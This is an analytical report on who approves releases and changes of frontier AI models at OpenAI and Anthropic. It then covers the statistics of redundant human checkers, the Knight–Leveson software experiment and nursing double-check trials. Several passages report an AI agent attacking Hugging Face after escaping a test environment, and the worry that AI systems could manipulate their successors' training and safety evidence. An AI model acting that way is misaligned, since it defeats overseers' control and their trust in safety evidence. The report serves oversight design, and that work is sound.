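# Independent checks on decisions to release or change advanced AI systems

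## Who approves a model release or a change, and what can be checked

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, largely decide for themselves when a new model is ready for use. A model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of data until it can write, reason, produce software or operate a computer for hours. The same abilities can help someone break into a network or make a weapon, and a model can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Since 2023, leading developers have published policies on how they assess these dangers and who in the company gives approval. At Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two senior executives make that decision.

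A sign-off is formal approval by a named person or group, without which a release or change does not go ahead. An independent check could supplement it, with someone who did not do or approve the work, and who does not depend on the approver, examining the evidence and forming a judgement.

A release decision is the decision to make a model available to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. Narrower releases get less attention than public launches but can involve more dangerous models. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers it had vetted. The model specialises in finding weaknesses in software and working out how to attack them. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release.

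### One release, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a "capability threshold" whose risks earlier safety work has not already addressed. OpenAI sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route to such harm that has no ready precedent.

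The work starts with automated tests. For biological weapons, experts have written tests that cover five stages of making one, from the idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. OpenAI sets in advance a score at which the model may have reached the threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best available tools attached, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

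Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by an outside organisation. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing of the protections, or finds them insufficient and proposes stricter conditions.

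Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the CEO or someone the CEO designates. That person decides whether to accept the remaining risk and makes the go or no-go decision.

### Who has the last word

The Safety Advisory Group has no veto in this sequence. Under the decision-making rules OpenAI set out in an appendix, leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, which it may renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs to make. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the rules explicitly state that the group cannot "filibuster".

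The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership. In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that this would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, which could stop or delay a launch. However, the framework does not require OpenAI to wait for the committee before a launch.

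These rules are changing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two warnings from the preceding weeks. OpenAI's own agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July, and there was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and by early December it had apparently not published a new version.

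The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the old version that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026. It had not promised to update the framework first, and it has described many new safeguards since the summer. But as far as outsiders can tell, the public rules on who approves a Critical model are still the ones OpenAI wrote when it had no such model.

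The fullest later account is OpenAI's blog post of November 18, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The post is vague about who conducts that review, saying that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 framework the group reviews every covered deployment, and it is unclear whether it now reviews fewer cases or the post is just loosely worded. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

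Anthropic organises approval around a Risk Report, a written assessment of its models' risks and of its reasons for going ahead. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, the company publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each new model, though a significantly more capable public model gets a separate analysis in between. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it. The draft and comments then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for deployment or further development go ahead.

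The two executives inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission, only after they have made the decision. The exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, in which a developer argues that its models are acceptable because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two executives, also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so probably has a large say in whether a decision needs the Board's approval.

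NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the current officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he writes that he leads much of the company's safety work. He therefore knows the material better than almost any outsider could, but when he signs he is partly judging work that he leads. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering an update to this policy meant to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

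Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have their own frameworks, and their approval processes may differ from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Twelve companies published such frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores all twelve on 65 weighted criteria across four dimensions, one of which is governance. Its rationale is that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, but it is still unclear what each framework commits its company to do.

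### Decisions with similar stakes

Mistakes can do serious damage at other points besides a release. A high-stakes change is a change to a model, or to its training, instructions, safeguards or test environment, that could cause serious harm if wrong. Many of these changes are smaller and faster than a release, and the published rules cover them less well.

One decision to check is whether to start or continue a large training run. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI mostly examines finished models, though it can select a checkpoint during development if its forecasts point to severe risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards while it is still being built. By September 2026, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model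 learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Internal deployment is risky mainly because, as Anthropic explains, AI systems in wide use inside an AI company could get the opportunity to manipulate how the company trains their successors and the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Yet Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the company has determined that it could pose risks, from misbehaviour in high-stakes settings or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic deploys such a model internally between two reports, the next report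 explains, after the fact, how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents used only internally when they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases" and refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides.

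Developers can also change a model's safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that track what the model does, and limits on who may use it. Loosening one of these can undo the basis on which an executive approved a release months earlier. Developers have an ongoing reason to loosen safeguards because they cost money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at 20% during development. OpenAI requires a new review when a significant change in deployment conditions means an existing report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are new features, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and permission for customers to retrain it. This requirement depends on someone noticing that a change is significant. If it is unclear whether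 the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides, but only once someone brings it the question.

A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, is even easier to change. Editing one line can alter a model's behaviour for every user, with no retraining. OpenAI's examples of covered changes don't include prompt edits. The general wording could cover them, but only if the person making the edit or a colleague thought to raise it.

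The last case is the removal of protections for a test, where the safety process itself creates the hazard. To find out the worst a model can do, testers must run a version that hardly ever refuses and give it powerful tools. If the test environment fails to contain that version, it can act on outside systems. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain a capable model. It now monitors its frontier models across most internal settings and trains them without live internet access. Test set-ups therefore deserve some of the scrutiny that companies reserve for launches.

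### Four things a checker can examine

An "independent check" can mean checking the evidence, the reasoning, compliance with procedure, or whether the approved change is the one the company made. A clean result on one of these is weak grounds for confidence in the others.

Checking the evidence means rerunning tests, reading logs, and asking whether the testers tried hard enough. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public log of policy changes that, during its first year under the policy, some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, but tests like that understate what a model can do and mislead everyone who later relies on the results, however senior. A newer worry is that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments.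 Anthropic accepts that analysts would then have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence.

Two people can also accept every test result and still disagree about what to conclude. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. Anthropic used to attach fixed lists of controls to future capability levels. It now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make, but concedes that parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Engineers can check a bridge design against a building code, but people checking AI safety reasoning must, for now, rely mostly on their own judgement.

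In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had now met a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Rerunning a test could not confirm or refute such a determination, so a checker would have to evaluate the forecast.

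Compliance with procedure is much easier to check. A reviewer can find out whether the company ran the tests on time, whether the right people saw the report, and whether the right person signed. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it kept to its main procedural commitments, but its policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of evaluations three days late, which was a breach but almost certainly harmless. A potentially harmful decision that follows the rules is more worrying. For example, an OpenAI executive could release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group without breaking any of the decision-making rules, and a compliance reviewer would have nothing to report.

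A deployed system may differ from what was approved. An executive approves a description of the model, its filters and its intended users. Engineers then deploy code, weights and settings, and they can load the wrong version or leave a filter switched off. For models at the High level, OpenAI requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to systems and infrastructure, keep a way to reverse them, and have more than one person review changes to critical infrastructure. Anthropic's non-binding security plans of October 2024 included mandatory code review and authorisation by several people for access to model weights. Both companies list these measures under security, and the measures are mainly meant to stop theft and tampering. They catch a faulty safeguard only if the reviewer knows what the safety approval assumed. OpenAI's newer practice of having teams of its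 strongest models try to break out of its containment is closer to the check needed here, because it tests the actual system.

### How independent is the checker?

A second check adds little if the checker will only repeat the approver's mistakes or keep quiet about them. Four questions give a rough measure of independence: who employs and pays the checker, what the checker may see, whether the checker forms a view before learning the approver's, and what happens when the two disagree.

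OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little job independence, because the leadership it advises appoints its members and their terms come up for renewal every year. Anthropic's internal critics are also employees, although the company lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Outside reviewers can also have ties to the companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but NDTV notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. For formal external reviews, Anthropic bars reviewing organisations from holding a financial interest in the company and lets the Trust approve the choice of reviewer.

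Checkers can test only what they are allowed to see, so someone who receives only the finished report can test its reasoning but has to take the evidence on trust. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Before July 2026, the policy promised the complete version to all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and "all other relevant materials", and any other employee can request a summary, within limits.

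The order of review and decision deserves more attention than it gets. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published procedure appears to require anyone to record a judgement from the raw evidence before seeing the company's own. Anthropic's Board and Trust receive the report together with the decision. Its internal reviewers comment before the executives decide, which is better, but they read a draft that already argues for a conclusion. External reviewers also start from the company's report, which Anthropic shares with them within a week of submitting it to the Board and the Trust. OpenAI's group makes its recommendation before leadership formally decides, although its members may well know what leadership hopes to hear.

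A negative result from a binding check stops a decision, while an advisory check only informs it. The Safety Advisory Group is advisory, but OpenAI's board can stop a decision if it chooses to step in. At Anthropic, the Board and the Trust have a binding check on decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk. For other decisions, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a report even after reading a damning comment from a colleague, then forward the comment to the Board with their decision.

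## What probability theory says about a second check

Suppose a new model has a serious defect, such as a filter that lets some dangerous requests through, and the person checking the release has a 0.1 probability of missing it. The company adds a second checker who is just as good, and either of them can stop the release. If their misses are independent, meaning that the second checker is no more likely to miss the defect when the first has missed it, the probability that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

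Multiplying the two checkers' miss rates gives the probability that both miss a defect only if the misses are independent. In general, that probability is the first checker's miss rate times the probability that the second checker misses a defect that the first missed. Dependence is the degree to which the first miss makes the second more likely. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, considered one worker checking another's work. They wrote that two equally accurate workers with no dependence would have a joint error rate equal to the square of the individual rate, but called this situation "most unusual".

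### Why two people miss the same defect

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In an example from Swain and Guttmann, a technician calibrates three instruments with test equipment he set up himself. If each calibration had an independent 0.01 chance of going wrong, all three would go wrong about once in a million times. But a mistake in the setup, which also has a probability of 0.01, makes all three wrong. Swain and Guttmann guessed that nine times out of ten the technician would become suspicious when the second instrument also needed adjusting. The probability that all three end up wrong is then 0.001, a thousand times the figure for independent errors. Two reviewers who read results from the same faulty test environment are in a similar position, except that they may never see anything suspicious.

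Their other example, a tax return, helps show which mistakes a second check can catch. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice in the same direction will probably repeat any slip, but adding from the bottom up the second time makes a repeat much less likely. If he waits a day and starts afresh, his arithmetic errors on the two days are practically independent, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way both times. A tax firm that works from a customer's false but believable records can't correct them, however good its accountants are. Similarly, an outside reviewer who has only a developer's finished report can't correct faulty test results in it.

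Two checkers can also miss the same defects without sharing evidence or communicating, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose 90% of defects are easy to find and each checker misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each checker misses 91% of them. Each checker's overall miss rate is then 0.1, as before, but the probability that both miss a given defect is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or about 0.083. The second checker therefore catches less than a fifth of the defects that the first one misses.

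### The dependence formulas

Swain and Guttmann rarely had data on how often one person's error followed another's, so they reduced dependence to five levels. In the table, N is the second checker's miss rate when working alone. The last two columns use the example above, in which each checker has a miss rate of 0.1.

| Dependence | Probability that the second checker misses a defect the first has missed | With N = 0.1 | Both miss |
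|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five are cases of one formula. If d is the degree of dependence, the second checker's miss probability after a first miss is d + (1 − d)N, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this is that the second checker repeats the first one's miss a fraction d of the time and otherwise does a fresh check, which misses with probability N. With high dependence (d = 1/2), the second check can therefore catch at most half of the defects the first one missed, even if fresh checks are perfect.

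Analysts choose the level by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advised them to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. They also advised taking the higher level when in doubt between two. By these criteria, two colleagues from the same team who read the same report on the same afternoon are far from independent.

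The values of d were also judgements. Swain and Guttmann considered putting the three middle levels at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to complete dependence, but rejected this because they thought the jump from zero to low dependence was much too large. They called their final values interim and hoped that others would improve on them. Yang and Park write that the values never had a documented technical basis, but that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

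Yang and Park tried to estimate d from records of student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. They looked at eight pairs of actions by the same operator, and their estimates run from about 20% to 100%. I would not read much into these figures, because each rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and all eight pairs had at least one joint failure, which biases the sample upwards.

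The method is more useful than these first results. A company could plant 200 known defects in material for review and have two people look for them separately. Suppose each misses 20, including 8 that both miss. If their misses were independent, the expected number missed by both would be only 2. Yang and Park's formula then gives d = (8 − 2)/(20 − 2), or one third, which lies between moderate and high dependence. The estimate is rough because there are so few misses, but it is better than guessing the level of dependence from the organisation chart.

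*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows that the formulas also contradict the laws of probability unless both checkers have the same error rate. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of defects and the second, an expert, misses 1%. The formula for high dependence gives a joint miss rate of about 5%, but the two can't both miss 5% of defects if the expert misses only 1%. The result makes sense only if the first check makes the expert worse than she would be alone, for instance because she sees a colleague's approval and reads less carefully. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model for assessing this kind of effect, based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

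### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested independence directly, using software, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Some engineers hoped to make critical systems more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions at once and takes a majority vote. The method was attractive because independent versions would rarely fail on the same input.

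Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same one million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

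Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The published counts imply that when one version failed, any given other version failed on the same input about 2% of the time. This is below the "low dependence" level on the nuclear scale. But the average version failed on only 0.07% of inputs, so the dependence made joint failures of a pair roughly 35 times as common as independence predicts. A little dependence distorts the calculation more when individual errors are rarer, which makes multiplying small probabilities an unreliable way to show that a catastrophic defect will almost never get through.

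Some of the shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings. Each program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. In one such pair of programs, the first failed on 231 inputs and the second on 37, and the first also failed on all 37 of those. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

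Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or compilers and tests may catch one person's random slips but leave the misconceptions that many people share. If the second explanation is right, a final reviewer of an AI release has a harder job than the average miss rate implies, because the remaining defects have already survived several rounds of checking. Working at different universities did not guarantee independence either. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved versions from both universities.

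The result led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the main objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought the programming process was too casual, the testing inadequate and the program too small to allow real diversity. They also pointed to their own six-version experiment, in which they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

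Knight and Leveson answered most of this well. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults is a poor guide to how often programs fail together, and they found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. Knight and Leveson's versions also failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had reported failure rates. The critics had also used students. Still, this was one small program, and Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to others.

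The best evidence on the dispute is a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, developed using a method close to the one the critics favoured. Knight and Leveson report that this study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

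Redundancy can still greatly reduce failures. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on average 700 times per million inputs, and a majority vote of three versions failed about 40 times. Independence would have predicted about one failure, so anyone relying on that prediction would have overestimated the system's reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems. Language models can now write code cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions of one program, although versions from similar models may well share their errors.

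### More checks, more false alarms

A second checker who can stop a bad release can also stop a sound one. If each checker wrongly stops a sound release with probability 0.05, and these mistakes are independent, both let it through with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The pair therefore wrongly stops a sound release with probability 0.0975, almost twice the rate of a single checker.

The value of a second independent check depends on how common serious defects are. If 100 of 1,000 releases have one, the second checker catches nine more of them and wrongly stops about 43 more sound releases, or almost five for each extra defect caught. If only 10 of the 1,000 are defective, the second checker catches an average of 0.9 more and wrongly stops about 47, or more than 50 for each extra defect caught. The second check may still be worthwhile if the defect could help someone shut down a hospital's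 network and a wrongful stop delays a release by a week. It would clearly not be worthwhile for every small edit to a system prompt, so a company has to decide which changes are high-stakes before it can decide who should check them.

Dependence between checkers helps the company by lowering the combined false-alarm rate. Swain and Guttmann noted that the effects of dependence are "not unidirectional", because it makes overall success more likely when several people must all get something right. If the checkers' false alarms are highly dependent, the combined rate is about 0.074, compared with 0.0975 if they are independent. With complete dependence, it stays at 0.05. A second checker who always agrees with the first causes no additional delays but also catches no additional defects, so a company whose reviewers rarely disagree may have a second check that does nothing.

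If both checkers must object before a release stops, the probability of a wrongful stop falls to 0.0025, but the pair misses a defect whenever either checker does, with probability 0.19, which is worse than with one checker. A majority vote among three checkers does better than one checker on both counts, with a probability of 0.028 for a missed defect and about 0.007 for a wrongful stop. However, it requires three people, and these figures also rely on the doubtful assumption that the checkers' errors are independent.

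A less demanding option is to treat any disagreement as a reason to stop and look again. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that do this. On the Airbus A310, two separate programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much, since the crew can land safely without it. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways set signals to red when two programs disagreed. Both rules work because the system has a safe fallback. A developer that delays a new model usually has one too, since it can keep the old model in service. Delaying an urgent repair to a broken safeguard is different, because the vulnerability remains in the meantime.

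### When each checker relies on the other

So far, we have assumed that each checker works as hard in a pair as alone. Suppose both relax because they know about each other, and their miss rates rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Even if their misses are still independent, the joint miss rate is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two checkers together do barely better than one careful checker did alone, and almost all of the gain from 0.1 to 0.01 is lost.

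Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways that redundancy can backfire in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about whether more guards make nuclear sites more secure. Extra components can introduce new common-cause failures, as when an additional guard is working for the thieves. People can shirk because they assume somebody else will deal with a problem. And an organisation that feels safer can start taking bigger risks, which offsets the safety it has gained.

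The third danger can arise even if both checkers stay alert. A development team might prepare models less carefully for review because it trusts the reviewers to find the problems. If the number of releases with serious defects doubles, two independent checkers still let through far fewer than one checker did before the increase. But two highly dependent checkers miss 5.5% of the doubled number, slightly more than one checker missed before.

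Sagan's argument is much stronger for colleagues who share evidence and assumptions than for people who work separately. If misses are independent, people would have to relax a great deal before two checkers did worse than one careful checker, since each one's miss rate would have to rise from 0.1 to above about 0.32. At the high level of dependence, a rise to 0.17 is enough to cancel the whole benefit of the second check, and at 0.3 the joint miss rate is 0.195, almost twice that of the single careful checker.

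Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, give a different reply. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, they found crews who constantly watched one another's work and corrected mistakes, apparently without becoming careless. But a bad approach to a carrier deck is obvious within seconds, and the crew gets many chances a day to learn from such mistakes. A reviewer who misses a defect in an AI model may not find out for months, if ever.

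People may also respond to a second checker with rivalry rather than by relaxing. Swain and Guttmann mention that rivalry can produce negative dependence, in which one person's failure makes another's success more likely. They left it out of their formulas because the atmosphere in a nuclear plant is usually cooperative. A company can create some rivalry by rewarding the second checker for finding what the first one missed. It can also keep planting known defects in the material under review, so that both checkers have a reason to stay alert and managers can see whether their miss rates are moving towards 0.3.

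## Experiments on whether a second checker catches errors

Researchers studying double checking in medicine also plant known errors and count how many the checkers miss. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them, which makes it fairly easy to compare one checker with two on the same task.

### Nurses and planted errors

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treat a simulated patient. The researchers randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy requires two nurses to check, and 22 to give midazolam, a sedative that needs only one check. They planted two errors, a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Every pair in the double-checking group noticed the wrong vial, compared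 with 54% of the single-checking group. Only 33% of the double-checking group noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-checking group.

Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag of medicine. A nurse can find a wrong vial this way. An error in the prescribed dose is harder to find because the syringe can still match the prescription. The nurse has to work out whether the dose makes sense for this patient, which Pfeiffer treats as critical thinking rather than checking.

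An AI release involves both tasks. Confirming that engineers deployed the approved version of a model, with the approved filters, is like comparing a vial with a prescription, and a second person would probably help a lot. Deciding whether the test results justify a release is more like questioning the dose, which two thirds of the double-checking pairs failed to do.

These percentages come from very few people. Seven double-checking pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with two in the single-check group, and Alain Koyama, who led a systematic review of double checking in hospitals, gives a confidence interval that includes the possibility of no benefit. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. If one check catches 9% of wrong doses, two independent checks should catch about 17%, but the double-checking pairs caught almost twice that, which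 supports this suspicion.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports a larger trial in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used single checks in some rounds and independent double checks in others, in random order, so the trial compared the same nurses under both systems. The simulations contained 640 opportunities to detect an error. Nurses caught 66.3% with single checks and 77.7% with double checks, which took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

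| Planted errors | Caught by single check | Expected from two independent checks | Caught by double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial (Douglass and colleagues) | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| Wrong dose (Douglass and colleagues) | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Medication errors, all nurses (2026 trial) | 66% | 89% | 78% |
| The same, under five years' experience | 73% | 93% | 67% |
| The same, more experienced nurses | 63% | 86% | 83% |

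The third column is calculated from the second. For all nurses in the 2026 trial, the shortfall corresponds to a dependence of about 0.49 in the nuclear industry's formula, almost exactly the level that Swain and Guttmann called high. This figure probably reflects both shared blind spots and reduced effort, since either would make a pair catch fewer errors than two independent checkers.

Only the more experienced nurses clearly gained from double checking. Nurses with less than five years of clinical work caught slightly fewer errors in pairs than alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

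All these nurses knew roughly what to look for, because they were checking a short standard list that includes the drug and the dose. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could score every check. A reviewer of a new AI model has no list that covers all the ways the model could be dangerous, and nobody can score the review when it is done.

### Trials with real patients

In a trial that Mary Beth Modic and colleagues published in 2016, nurses at the Cleveland Clinic gave about 5,200 doses of insulin to 266 patients over four weeks. For double-checked doses, according to Cleveland Clinic's *CNS Studies Insulin Double-Checking Procedure* (2016), a colleague looked up the order and the blood glucose result, verified the insulin and the dose in the syringe, and confirmed that the patient needed it. About 71% of doses were free of errors with this check and 66% without it. Almost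 all the errors were in timing, which a second look at the syringe can't correct. When the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses and between patients, they found that double checking reduced only omitted doses.

Even this small benefit is doubtful. Koyama points out that nurses in the double-checking group reported errors anonymously, while the researchers searched medical records for errors in the other group. People tend to under-report their own errors, so the method favoured double checking. Koyama also writes that the trial randomised five hospital units, whereas Cleveland Clinic says it randomised nurses. If it randomised units, the trial compared only five of them, and an ordinary difference between units could look like an effect of checking.

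Koyama's review also covers a much bigger Australian trial, which Kruse and colleagues published in 1992. The trial included 129,234 doses given over 46 weeks on three wards for elderly patients. Two wards switched between single and double checking, in opposite orders, and the third double-checked throughout as a control. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, so double-checking prevented about one error per 1,160 doses. Errors also became less common on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because the staff knew about the study. An AI developer that makes a few dozen release decisions a year could not run a trial large enough to measure so small a benefit.

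Emergency physicians' work is closer to a release decision, because they often have to decide with incomplete information. *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) followed a random sample of 1,680 patients in six French emergency departments. Each department worked for one period with regular cross-checking between physicians and for another without it. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* reports that cross-checking significantly reduced adverse events, mainly near misses. This is encouraging evidence that colleagues can catch one another's errors of judgement, but weaker evidence that they can prevent disasters, because a near miss does no harm. None of the 13 studies in Koyama's review measured harm to patients either.

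### Less effort in a pair

The 2026 nursing trial directly tested whether people work less hard when someone else will also check. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. The same might happen at an AI company if the staff who run safety tests know that a committee will review the results.

People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones, so they couldn't tell who else was shouting. Students made 82% as much noise as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% as much when they believed five others were.

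Shouting requires no judgement, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much a reviewer would relax. But the same researchers found a remedy in 1981 that may apply better to reviewers. Students who thought the experimenter could measure each person's noise separately shouted as loudly in a group as they did alone. A company could record what each reviewer found before combining their comments, so that one reviewer's thorough work doesn't conceal that another found nothing.

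Some people also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted errors in giving opioids, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. The item checked most often was the dose, which just under half of them checked. A signature on a review form would not show how many items the reviewer had completed.

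### Seeing the first answer

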